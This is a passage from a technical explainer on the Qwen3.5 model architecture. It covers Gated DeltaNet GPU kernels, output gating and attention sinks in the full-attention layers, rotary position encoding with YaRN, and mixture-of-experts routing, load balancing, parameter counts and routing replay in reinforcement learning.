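The Gated DeltaNet head's work grows only eightfold from one row to the next, and the two kinds of head do the same amount of work at about 700 tokens. Qwen3.5's full-attention layers have 32 heads of 256 components instead of 64 heads of 128. The total number of components is the same, so the ratios also hold for whole layers if we leave out their weight matrices.

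### From formulas to kernels

How much of this advantage a user gets depends on the kernels, the programs that run on the GPU. The early speed measurements are mostly of historical interest. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that, with 1.3 billion parameters on a single H100, DeltaNet trained faster than a standard transformer on longer texts. Yang and colleagues then found that adding the decay gate barely reduced speed, though both versions processed 2,000 to 3,000 fewer tokens per second than Mamba2. At 2,048 tokens, the transformer was still the fastest because its attention kernel was highly optimised.

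The open library Flash Linear Attention made these methods widely available in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Qwen's engineers identified two weaknesses in its version, which they describe in Alibaba Cloud's *FlashQLA*. It runs the algorithm as a series of separate kernels, so U, W and the states travel out to main memory and back between steps. And the kernel that carries the state forward starts only one block of work per head and text. If eight chips share Qwen3.5's 64 value heads, a single long prompt gives each chip eight blocks, while an H200 has 132 processors to keep busy. (Splitting the value dimension gains a factor of two to four.)

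FlashQLA compromises between fusing all the steps and processing segments of the text in parallel. Fusing everything into one kernel saves memory traffic but leaves the processors idle. Parallel segments keep the processors busy, but each segment needs its starting state, and computing that takes a lot of extra work between the steps to be fused. FlashQLA therefore uses two fused kernels and computes the starting states between them. It segments the text only when there are few heads and texts to process.

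The decay gate allows a further shortcut. If a head's state decays quickly, the computation for a segment can start from an empty state a little earlier in the text and have almost the right state by the time it reaches the segment. Alibaba Cloud reports that this works for 60 to 80 percent of the linear-attention heads, with a run-up of six to eight chunks, though its post doesn't say which model or texts the figures come from. At 64 tokens per chunk, those heads retain almost nothing from more than about 500 tokens back, so any long-range memory in the recurrent layers must be mainly in the remaining heads.

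On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, FlashQLA ran two to three times as fast as the Triton kernels in the forward pass and about twice as fast in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, from the same company, repeats these figures without a new test. Outside developers have adopted the code, and the release news in Flash Linear Attention's *fla core* lists FlashQLA as an optional backend from July 2026.

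### When the training kernel is missing

In one reported case outside Alibaba, Verma tried to move a reinforcement-learning run from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, and it crashed on the first training step with an illegal memory access. The Flash Linear Attention library wasn't installed, so the Gated DeltaNet layers fell back to plain PyTorch code. Verma blames a bug in that fallback when the model is split across chips and trained through small add-on matrices. Lower learning rates and smaller batches didn't help. Verma went back to the older model instead of installing the library, so the diagnosis is untested. It is still sensible, as Verma suggests, to check that the kernel loads and run one training step before starting a long job.

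The other case concerns Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, surveyed the available code in July 2026 and found no backward pass that used Blackwell's new matrix units for the step carrying gradients from chunk to chunk. Open libraries ran that step in Triton. Their own kernel, which used those units, first deadlocked or produced illegal machine code, and later gave invalid numbers because an exponential overflowed. Once corrected, it matched a high-precision reference to within about 0.3 percent on most shapes, but it was 8 times slower than the Triton version at 512 tokens and 78 times slower at 2,048.

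### What a kernel benchmark measures

The triangular inverse accounts for less than 1 percent of the multiplications above, but it can take a large share of the time because substitution is sequential. *When Good Enough Is Optimal* (2026) replaces the exact inverse with an approximation built from matrix multiplications. This made the inverse 4.2 to 5.2 times as fast and cut the cycles for the whole Gated DeltaNet computation by 18 to 25 percent, which implies that the inverse had taken between a fifth and a third of the total. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) reports a similar speedup for the inverse alone, up to 4.3 times on neural processing units. Kernel benchmarks like these are good evidence about one operation on one chip at the tested sizes.

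Measured speed also depends on what the timer includes. *Technical Report* (2026), on AI-assisted kernels for Gated DeltaNet prefill, describes a timer that excludes the overhead of Python and the benchmark software, and warns that gains can depend on the workload. A fast kernel may also give wrong results. Shah and Shrestha re-examined 2,638 machine-generated kernels for common operations that had already passed another system's checks, and found that 39.5 percent failed in ways that no rounding tolerance could excuse. Most of these failures returned an ordinary number where the reference returned an invalid or infinite one.

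For Qwen3.5, the largest omission is the rest of the model. Alibaba Cloud calls the overhead of the Gated DeltaNet layers "non-negligible" but doesn't say what share of total time they take, so we can't calculate how much a kernel that is three times as fast would speed up the whole model. The gain may be small, because the chunked recurrence needs only about 0.26 billion multiplications per token across all 45 Gated DeltaNet layers, while the active weights need roughly 17 billion. In a prefill of 262,144 tokens, the 15 full-attention layers add another 32 billion per token on average.

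## The full-attention layers: gates, positions and stability

Qwen3.5 relies on the full attention in every fourth layer to look up exact details that the recurrent states have lost. Alibaba changed four things in these layers compared with Qwen3, and the published support for the changes is uneven:

| Feature | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per head | 128 | 256 | Alibaba's statement |
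| Components that encode position | all 128 | 64 of 256 | Alibaba's statement |
| Gate on the output | none | one number per component | controlled training runs |
| Normalisation | RMSNorm | zero-centred RMSNorm with weight decay | Alibaba's description of a fault in Qwen3 |

### From the token's vector to the gated output

The layer computes 32 queries, 2 keys and 2 values, each with 256 components, from a normalised vector x of 4,096 numbers. Sixteen query heads share each key and value, which keeps the KV cache small. The largest open Qwen3 model had 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads of 128 components, so Qwen3.5 has the same total widths but divides them among half as many heads. Each head can compare tokens on more features, but the layer can form only 32 attention patterns instead of 64. Alibaba Cloud lists the wider heads as an enhancement but doesn't give a reason or report a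 test.

The layer then multiplies the heads' outputs by a gate:

gₜ = σ(W_g xₜ)

yₜ = W_o (gₜ ⊙ oₜ)

Here oₜ holds the 8,192 outputs of the 32 heads, gₜ is a gate of the same length with values between 0 and 1, and W_o maps the gated result back to 4,096 numbers. The layer computes the gate from the current token, which also supplies the query, and not from earlier tokens. The matrix W_g has about 34 million parameters per layer, or about half a billion across all 15 layers.

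### Attention sinks and massive activations

Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head returns a weighted average of values even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models work around this by putting most of the weight on an attention sink, a token, usually the first, whose value is close to zero. If the sink gets 96 percent of the weight, the head's output shrinks to about 4 percent of the other tokens' average.

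The first token needs a distinctive key to attract that much weight in any text. Models produce one by writing huge numbers, called massive activations, into a few components of the token's vector. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found two components above 1,000 in Qwen3-235B-A22B. The normalisation before the attention layer divides the vector by its root mean square, which leaves the huge components dominant and makes the rest tiny. The resulting key is almost the same in every text.

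Large numbers are a problem in 16-bit training because they are rounded coarsely. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers just above 1,024 are 8 apart, so adding 3 to 1,024 still gives 1,024.

A gate can shrink the output directly. When the input to the sigmoid is −3.1, the gate is about 0.04, which has the same effect as the sink in the example above. Training then puts less pressure on the model to develop a sink or the activations that support it.

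### What the controlled runs found

Qwen's researchers and academic colleagues tested this in 2025. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) compares more than 30 variants of two full-attention models, a mixture of experts with 15 billion parameters (2.54 billion active) and a dense model with 1.7 billion. For the main comparison, they trained each mixture-of-experts variant on 400 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens.

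In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | MMLU | Weight on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the output, one per component | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% | 94 |
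| On the output, one per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.06 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, the same for every token | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% | 892 |

Qwen3.5 uses the best variant, which has one gate value per component. In the study, this variant's gate values averaged 0.116, so it suppressed most of the heads' output. Gating reduced the average size of the output from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the level in the model without a gate, which suggests that the gate had replaced the attention sink in keeping the output small.

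Extra parameters don't explain the improvement from gating. Sixteen more query heads added 201 million parameters, the same number as the best gate, but only lowered perplexity to 5.953. A gate with one value per head added just 1.6 million and lowered perplexity to 5.792.

Removing the attention sink doesn't explain all of the perplexity gain either. A gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1, which cannot switch a head off, left the sink almost intact but still gave nearly half of the gain. Normalising each head's output without a gate gave about two thirds of it. The paper's explanation is that, without a non-linear step between them, the matrix that produces the values and the matrix that combines the outputs act as a single linear map whose rank cannot exceed the width of the head. Both the gate and the normalisation add such a step, which lets the layer compute functions that the linear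 map cannot.

The gate helped less in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the gated version had narrower feed-forward networks to keep the parameter count equal. It lowered perplexity by 1.3 percent after 400 billion tokens and by 0.8 percent after 3.5 trillion, compared with 4.4 percent in the mixture-of-experts model.

The evidence that the gate improves stability is stronger. In a 48-layer version trained on 400 billion tokens, doubling the learning rate to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without the gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. In a run on one trillion tokens at the same high rate, the model without a gate diverged, while the gated model reached its best result. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate helps partly by reducing rounding errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because training at the high rate was still unstable when they clipped the layers'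 outputs at 300 or 100 instead.

Other experiments mostly support the account of sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates computed from the current representation eliminated sinks, whether per head or per component, but fixed gates and gates computed only from a token's identity or position did not. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured a largest activation of 17,536 without a gate and 378 with one. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin could not reproduce the fall in sinks, but their models had only about one million parameters, so their result is weak evidence here.

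### The gate inside a hybrid

All the runs in the table used full attention in every layer. In a hybrid, linear attention already lowers the activations, so the gate has less to correct. The 2026 paper by Qiu and colleagues includes a controlled comparison of two hybrids, one with the gate and one without. Both have the same three-to-one mix as Qwen3.5, with 2 billion parameters and 120 billion training tokens. Adding the gate reduced the largest activation from 1,800 to 1,100 and the training loss from 1.926 to 1.921, which lowers perplexity by about half a percent.

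The same paper reports a largest activation of 38.5 for Qwen3-Next. The gate alone had a much smaller effect in the controlled pair, so other differences in design or training probably account for much of this low figure. The paper also reports that Qwen3-Next still has attention sinks, though they are weaker than in the other models examined. Alibaba Cloud stated more optimistically that the gate "helps eliminate" sinks and massive activations.

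Qwen3.5-397B-A17B shows the same remnant. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the token that received the most attention. Between full-attention layers, its largest component averaged about 24, compared with 5.7 for two ordinary tokens. It nearly always peaked just before the next full-attention layer, at about twice its highest earlier value in that group of linear-attention layers. These values are too small to cause much difficulty in 16-bit arithmetic, but the model evidently still forms a sink for each full-attention layer.

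Su and colleagues also trained small hybrids, with 340 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens, with and without the gate. The results on retrieval were mixed. With full attention in every third layer, the gate raised the score for extracting facts from documents from 54.6 to 65.1, but lowered the score for finding a random identifier hidden in a text from 63.6 to 5.0. With a single full-attention layer, it lowered the score for finding a hidden number from 97.0 to 16.8. Such scores are erratic in small models. Without the gate, the model with a single full-attention layer scored 25.8 on random identifiers, but a larger version scored 2.6. I would not conclude that the gate harms retrieval in Qwen3.5, but the evidence that it helps comes mainly from models with full attention throughout.

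### Zero-centred normalisation

The fourth change concerns the learned scales in the normalisation layers. Ordinary RMSNorm computes

γ ⊙ x / rms(x)

where rms(x) is the root mean square of the vector's components and γ holds one learned scale per component. Qwen3 also applied this step to queries and keys, a technique called QK-Norm. With all scales at 1, a query or key of 128 components has length √128, so attention scores stay between about −11 and 11. The learned scales can undo this limit. If they all grew to 3 for both queries and keys, scores could reach about 102, and the softmax could put practically all its weight on one token.

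Alibaba Cloud reports that some of Qwen3's normalisation weights did become abnormally large. Weight decay would restrain them. But applied to γ, it pulls the scale towards 0 and so weakens the signal. Zero-centred RMSNorm avoids this by learning the difference from 1:

(1 + w) ⊙ x / rms(x)

Weight decay now pulls w towards 0 and the scale towards 1. The reasoning is sound, and Qwen has kept the method in its later design. But the post doesn't report a run that isolates the method's effect, so we can't tell how much it contributes to stability.

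Even with all four changes, the architecture can still become unstable. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes training a 25-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3.5 structure at deliberately excessive learning rates. With AdamW, a standard optimiser, the model had 4.3 loss spikes per 10,000 steps at twice the optimal rate and 183 at four times the optimal rate. At three times the optimal rate, adding a further gate after the normalisation layers cut the spikes from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps. The Qwen3.5 structure had already worked in full-scale training, so these tests measure its safety margin at learning rates too high for a real run.

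### Position encoding on a quarter of each head

The dot product of a query and a key does not depend on how far apart the two tokens are. Rotary position encoding adds this dependence by grouping the components of each query and key into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product of a query at position t and a key at position i, the common part of the rotation cancels, so their positions affect the result only through the distance t − i.

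Qwen3.5 rotates 64 of each head's 256 components, which makes 32 pairs. With the base of 10,000,000 that Qwen gives in the model card, pair j turns by

θⱼ = 10,000,000^(−j/32) radians per token, for j from 0 to 31

The fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 38 million. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones give a rough sense of long distances. (For images and video, the model divides the pairs among time, height and width.)

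The other 192 components of the head do not depend on position, so the head can use them to match content equally well at any distance. Alibaba Cloud's claim that partial rotation improves extrapolation to longer texts is therefore plausible, but the post gives no comparison with full rotation.

A hybrid's linear-attention layers process tokens in order, so it may not need position encoding. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another hybrid with linear attention, has none. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that Qwen tested versions with and without rotary encoding and found little difference during pretraining. After post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the version without it had a substantially higher rate of endless generation, in which the model fails to stop writing. Qwen therefore kept the encoding.

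The paper doesn't give the rates or explain the cause, so it is hard to say whether other training methods would avoid the problem, as Moonshot's may have done. The finding still matters for reading architecture comparisons, because most of them stop at pretraining and would not have revealed it.

### Stretching the context to a million tokens

Rotary encoding also makes it harder for a model to handle texts longer than those it was trained on. Ten of Qwen3.5's 32 pairs do not complete a full turn within the native context of 262,144 tokens. Beyond that length, they produce angles between query and key that did not occur in training.

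YaRN, a 2023 method by Bowen Peng and colleagues, slows these pairs down. For a context four times as long, the ten slowest pairs turn at a quarter of their original speed, which brings their angles back into the range seen in training. With YaRN's usual settings, the 15 fastest pairs keep their speed, which preserves the encoding of local word order, and the seven in between slow down by a smaller factor. YaRN also slightly rescales the attention scores. Four times the native context is 1,048,576 tokens, and Qwen gives a supported maximum of 1,010,000.

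Users switch this on by setting the factor to 4 in the model's configuration. Common serving software then slows the encoding in short texts too, which may reduce quality. The model card therefore recommends choosing a factor that suits the typical text length, such as 2 for texts of about 524,288 tokens.

The 2025 gating study shows how large the cost can be. Qiu and colleagues trained models for a context of 32,000 tokens and used YaRN to extend it to 128,000, also a factor of four. They tested them on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracking tasks:

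| Model | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, original context | 88.9 | 83.2 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Gate, original context | 90.6 | 84.6 | 79.8 | – | – |
| No gate, with YaRN | 82.9 | 61.2 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gate, with YaRN | 88.1 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

The gate made little difference within the original context, but after the extension it nearly doubled the score at 128,000 tokens. The authors suspect that models without a gate rely on sinks to regulate their attention scores and that YaRN disrupts this, but they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. Even the gated model lost 2.4 points at 4,000 tokens and 6.9 at 32,000. Qwen3.5 may lose less, since most of its layers have no rotary encoding for YaRN to alter.

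Alibaba Cloud states that it validated Qwen3-Next with YaRN at up to one million tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives more informative figures for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a later model with the same three-to-one layout. These scores are for the version with ordinary full attention, before Qwen replaced it with sparse attention. On RULER, the model scored 99.8 between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens and 90.1 between 512,000 and one million. On MRCR, where it must return the right one of eight similar passages from a long conversation, its score fell from 94.2 at 256,000 tokens to 30.7 at 512,000 and 20.7 at one million. A million-token setting may therefore be adequate for finding a distinctive fact but fail when the text contains several similar ones.

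## The sparse mixture of experts, with the parameters counted

Every layer of Qwen3.5, whether it uses Gated DeltaNet or full attention, ends with a mixture of experts that uses 11 of its 513 experts for each token. Together, the mixture-of-experts blocks hold about 98 percent of the model's parameters.

### One token's path through the experts

Each expert consists of three matrices:

E(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

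The input x is the token's normalised vector of 4,096 numbers. W_gate and W_up each map x to 1,024 numbers, and W_down maps the gated product of the two results back to 4,096.

The router holds one learned vector rᵢ of 4,096 numbers for each of the 512 routed experts. For each token, the layer takes four steps:

1. Score every expert: sᵢ = rᵢ·x
2. Keep the set T of the ten experts with the highest scores
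3. Turn those ten scores into weights: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), summed over j in T
4. Add up the outputs: y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x) + c·E_shared(x), summed over i in T

The ten weights add up to 1. If the best expert scores 3 and the tenth scores 1, the best one gets e² (about 7.4) times as much weight as the tenth. The model does not run the other 502 experts for this token.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same routing formula for Qwen3, without the shared expert. In Qwen3.5, the shared expert processes every token. The published code multiplies the expert's output by c, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. The usual argument for a shared expert is that it can learn what is useful for nearly all tokens, so the routed experts don't each have to store a copy. Alibaba Cloud's posts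 report no test of this.

Qwen3 used fewer experts, and used a larger share of them for each token:

| Per layer | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 128 | 512 |
| Chosen for each token | 8 | 10 |
| Shared experts | none | 1 |
| Share of routed experts in use | 6.25% | 1.95% |
| Possible selections | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) confirms the Qwen3 numbers for the 30-billion-parameter version, which has 48 such layers.

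### Why the experts need balancing

Without a countermeasure, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, becomes more useful and then receives still more tokens, while the other experts' parameters are wasted. An uneven load also slows computation, because experts sit on different chips and the busiest chip holds up the others. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the sparse form of the layer, added a penalty for uneven load.

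The common version today is

LBL = N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of selections that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it. Training adds a small multiple of this to the prediction error. Since fᵢ is a count, it has no useful gradient. The gradient passes through Pᵢ in proportion to fᵢ, so it pushes hardest against the experts already in heaviest use.

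The loss depends on which tokens are averaged. Suppose a layer with four experts processes a program and a poem of equal length. It splits the program's tokens evenly between experts 1 and 2, and the poem's between experts 3 and 4. On either text alone, f and P are both one half for two experts and zero for the others, so the loss is 4 · (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Over both texts together, every expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the loss is 1, the value for a perfectly even load. Computing the loss on each text separately therefore penalises specialisation even when the load is even overall.

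Training software usually made the separate measurement. It split each training batch across many chips, and each chip computed the loss on its own micro-batch, which often held only a few texts from one subject. In *Demons in the Detail*, a paper from Qwen and two universities, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead added up the selection counts across chips before computing the loss. Each chip sends only one number per expert. When the chips can't hold the whole batch at once, the software also adds up the counts over successive micro-batches.

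The table compares narrow and wide balancing in three model sizes. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model (active parameters) | Training tokens | Texts balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B (0.6B) | 400B | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15B (2.54B) | 400B | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43B (6.6B) | 120B | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

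These gains are large for a change in bookkeeping. In the smallest model, going from 2 to 8 texts helped more than going from four to six experts per token, which requires 50 percent more expert arithmetic.

A wider batch contains more tokens and more varied ones. To separate these effects, the researchers also computed the balancing loss on a random sample from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, compared with 8.038 for the full batch and 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches, so variety accounts for nearly all of the gain. Global balancing also led the router to use some experts much more for mathematics or code than for literature, while micro-batch balancing left little difference between subjects.

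Global balancing made training of the 43-billion-parameter model 5.8 percent slower, mostly because the load within individual micro-batches was now uneven. Adding back the micro-batch loss at a hundredth of the weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent, with little loss of quality. Alibaba Cloud cites the method in its account of Qwen3-Next, and *Function Over Form* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a newer routing scheme.

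### A fair start for the router

Routers settle into their choice of experts early in training, so an accidental preference in the first steps can have lasting effects. When Qiu and colleagues switched a model from micro-batch to global balancing after a tenth of its training, its final perplexity was 7.283, compared with 7.199 with global balancing from the start and 7.383 without global balancing.

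Alibaba Cloud reports that it normalises the router's parameters at initialisation to avoid biasing the router towards particular experts early in training. It cites *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (2023) for the technique. A longer router vector produces more extreme scores, which makes its expert more likely to be among the ten highest-scoring experts that the router selects. If scores behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, an expert whose vector is 10 percent longer than the rest is chosen about 55 percent more often.

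Random initialisation alone produces much smaller differences, though. With 4,096 independent components, vector lengths typically vary by about 1 percent, which changes an expert's selection rate by about 5 percent. Normalisation takes little compute and removes this bias, but the post includes no comparison showing how much it matters after full training.

Qwen also made an exception for the router in its next design, training it with the older AdamW optimiser instead of Muon, which it used for most of the model's matrices. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that Muon destabilised the router early in training. Using Muon for the router only later in training was safe but brought no significant gain.

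### Does adding experts help?

If the router picks ten experts per token, a layer with 512 experts does almost the same work per token as one with 128 experts of the same size, since only the scoring step grows. Alibaba Cloud states that, with global balancing, raising the total number of expert parameters while holding the active ones fixed "steadily reduces training loss". This is the central justification for the design, but the company's post gives no losses, model sizes or expert counts, so we can't calculate how much going from 128 to 512 experts reduced the loss or where the returns start to shrink.

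Qwen's later experiments suggest that lower loss may not bring better benchmark scores. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the team kept the total number of parameters fixed and replaced some experts with n-gram embeddings, which are large tables of vectors for short runs of tokens. The loss was 1.202 with no tables, 1.197 with a quarter of the parameters in tables and 1.201 with half. Benchmark scores showed no clear trend either. At that size, experts were not clearly a better use of extra parameters than lookup tables, which need hardly any arithmetic. When the team enlarged the tables without removing experts, the loss kept falling but benchmark scores levelled off. Scores could level off in the same way with very large numbers of experts.

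### Counting the parameters

The dimensions in Qwen's model card are enough to calculate both numbers in the name 397B-A17B. One expert has 3 × 4,096 × 1,024 = 12.58 million parameters.

| Part | Calculation | Total, billions | Active per token, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 60 layers × 512 × 12.58 million | 386.5 | 7.55 |
| Shared experts | 60 × 12.58 million | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Routers | 60 × 512 × 4,096 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
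| Gated DeltaNet | 45 × 118.0 million | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| Full attention | 15 × 104.9 million | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Input embeddings and output head | 2 × 248,320 × 4,096 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Sum | | 396.3 | 17.3 |

A Gated DeltaNet layer uses 84.4 million parameters to compute queries, keys, values and gates from each token's vector, 20,608 numbers in all. Its output matrix adds 33.6 million parameters and its short convolution about 50,000. A full-attention layer uses 71.3 million parameters to compute 17,408 numbers from each token's vector, and its output matrix is the same size as Gated DeltaNet's.

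The sum is 0.7 billion below the official total, probably mostly because it leaves out the vision encoder, which turns images into vectors. The download is 807 gigabytes, which at two bytes per parameter corresponds to about 403.5 billion parameters, more than the official total. The multi-token prediction module, which predicts several tokens ahead, would account for the excess if it contains one full-attention layer with its own 512 experts, or about 6.6 billion parameters.

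The 11 experts used in each of the 60 layers contribute 8.3 billion active parameters, or 48 percent of the active total. That total includes the whole input embedding table, although the model looks up only one row of it for each token. Without the table, the active total is 16.3 billion, and the experts' share is 51 percent. The attention layers of both kinds make up 6.9 billion of the active parameters, although they hold less than 2 percent of all parameters.

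This limits what sparser routing could save. Choosing five routed experts instead of ten would remove 3.8 billion active parameters, or about 22 percent. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested such cuts on the released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with 2,000 questions. Accuracy was 89.45 percent with the normal ten experts, 89.60 percent with eight and 87.35 percent with five. An adjustment that requires no retraining raised the five-expert score to 88.90 percent, and the remaining difference from the normal model was not statistically significant. The last few experts evidently contribute little on these questions, though a harder test might show a larger loss. Choosing fewer experts would not reduce the memory requirement, because a later token may be routed to any of the 512.

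### Arithmetic saved, memory traffic not always

If every token went through all the experts, each token would need about 395 billion multiplications by weights. Routing reduces this to about 16 billion per token, no matter how many users the server handles at once.

The saving in memory traffic depends on the batch. A server decoding for one user reads ten routed experts per layer, but different users' tokens generally need different experts, so a larger batch reads more of them. If every token picked its ten experts uniformly at random and independently of the others, a batch of B tokens would touch on average

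512 × (1 − (1 − 10/512)ᴮ)

routed experts per layer. The table applies this to all 60 layers, with weights in 16-bit precision:

| Tokens in the batch | Experts touched per layer | Expert weights read per step | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 GB | 15.1 GB |
| 8 | 75 | 113 GB | 14.1 GB |
| 32 | 240 | 362 GB | 11.3 GB |
| 128 | 471 | 711 GB | 5.6 GB |
| 256 | 509 | 768 GB | 3.0 GB |

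At 256 tokens the server reads nearly every expert, about as much as it would read without a router. Eight H200 chips can together read 38.4 trillion bytes a second, so reading these experts takes at least 20 milliseconds per step.

The cost per token still falls as the batch grows, but more slowly than in a dense model, where all users share every weight. In a batch of 256, each expert gets only five tokens on average. The H200 can perform about 200 operations per byte fetched, so an expert needs about 200 tokens to keep the arithmetic units busy, which takes a batch of roughly 10,000 tokens. The weights outside the routed experts need a batch of only about 200. This mainly affects decoding, since prefill already has large batches.

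Real routing is less even than this calculation assumes. Similar texts share more experts, especially if the experts have specialised, so a real batch should use fewer experts than the table shows. However, the most-used experts then process more tokens, and the chips that hold them may become the bottleneck. Any measured speed, including Alibaba's reported gains in decoding throughput, therefore depends on the batch size and to some extent on the texts.

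### When the trainer and the server pick different experts

Choosing the top ten experts also causes problems in reinforcement learning. Serving software generates the model's practice answers because it is fast. Separate training software then recomputes the probability of every token and updates the weights. The two programs add numbers in different orders and sometimes use different precision, so their results differ slightly.

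In a dense model, a small difference in the input causes a small difference in the output, but a router can magnify the difference. If two experts are nearly tied for the last slot among those selected, a rounding error can decide which one runs. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, gives an example in which the server uses experts 2 and 7 for a token while the trainer, with the same weights, uses 2 and 8. The trainer then adjusts expert 8, which the server did not use for that token.

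Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using its answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10 percent of the routers' selections differed between the two programs, and 94 percent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two sets of token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for a dense Qwen3 model. Qwen3.5 may be more prone to these differences because, for random scores, the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected is about a third smaller when choosing 10 of 512 experts than when choosing 8 of 128.

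The remedy, rollout routing replay, records which experts the server used and makes the trainer use them too. The trainer still computes the weights gᵢ from its own scores, so the router keeps learning. Replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075 and slowed training by 3.45 percent. For Qwen3.5, the record would contain 600 expert indices per token, or about 39 megabytes for an answer of 32,768 tokens at two bytes per index.

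Ma and colleagues worked at Xiaomi and Peking University. Qwen's researchers reached the same method indirectly. They had found that about 10 percent of the chosen experts also changed after each weight update, and they first replayed routes recorded by the trainer itself. Then *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), the paper on Qwen's training algorithm, reported that replay was no longer necessary, because the algorithm compares probabilities of whole answers, which fluctuate less than those of single tokens.

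Five months later, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, reported Qwen experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model in which replay was again essential. They used an algorithm that corrects each token for the change in its probability since the server wrote it:

p_new / q_old = (p_old / q_old) × (p_new / p_old)

Here q is the server's probability and p is the trainer's. The first factor on the right measures the mismatch between the server and the trainer, and the second measures the effect of updates made since the server generated the response. A change in which experts are selected can distort both factors.

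How much replay helped depended on how many updates the trainer made from each batch of answers. With one update, replaying the server's routes reduced the mismatch but did not improve the results. With two, training collapsed early without replay, and replaying the trainer's own recorded routes worked best. With four or eight, training stayed stable only when the server's routes were replayed. Zheng and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which replay makes the correction more accurate but trains a slightly different model from the one that will run, since the updated router might have chosen other experts.

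Alibaba Cloud's post lists rollout router replay among the techniques used for Qwen3.5. This fits the experiments, because Qwen3.5 was trained asynchronously. The server kept generating answers while the trainer updated the weights, so answers could be several updates old. The post doesn't isolate the effect of replay at 397 billion parameters, and Alibaba Cloud also used 8-bit precision throughout training and serving to keep the trainer and server consistent.

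Replay is not always worthwhile. *Relax* (2026) found that replay reduced the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38 percent, but rewards rose equally fast with and without it. *PR2* (2026) points out that fixed routes may keep training from reaching experts that the updated router would now select. *Router Drift Control* (2026) does not use replay. It discards the answers whose routes have changed most, and the trainer routes the rest normally.

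## Controlled training comparisons of the hybrid with its alternatives

The most direct way to measure the effect of linear attention is to train two models that differ only in their attention layers and give them the same tests. Nobody has published such a comparison at the size of Qwen3.5. The largest public one that includes Gated DeltaNet used models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and others used models with about one billion.

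### Decay, correction and attention in small models

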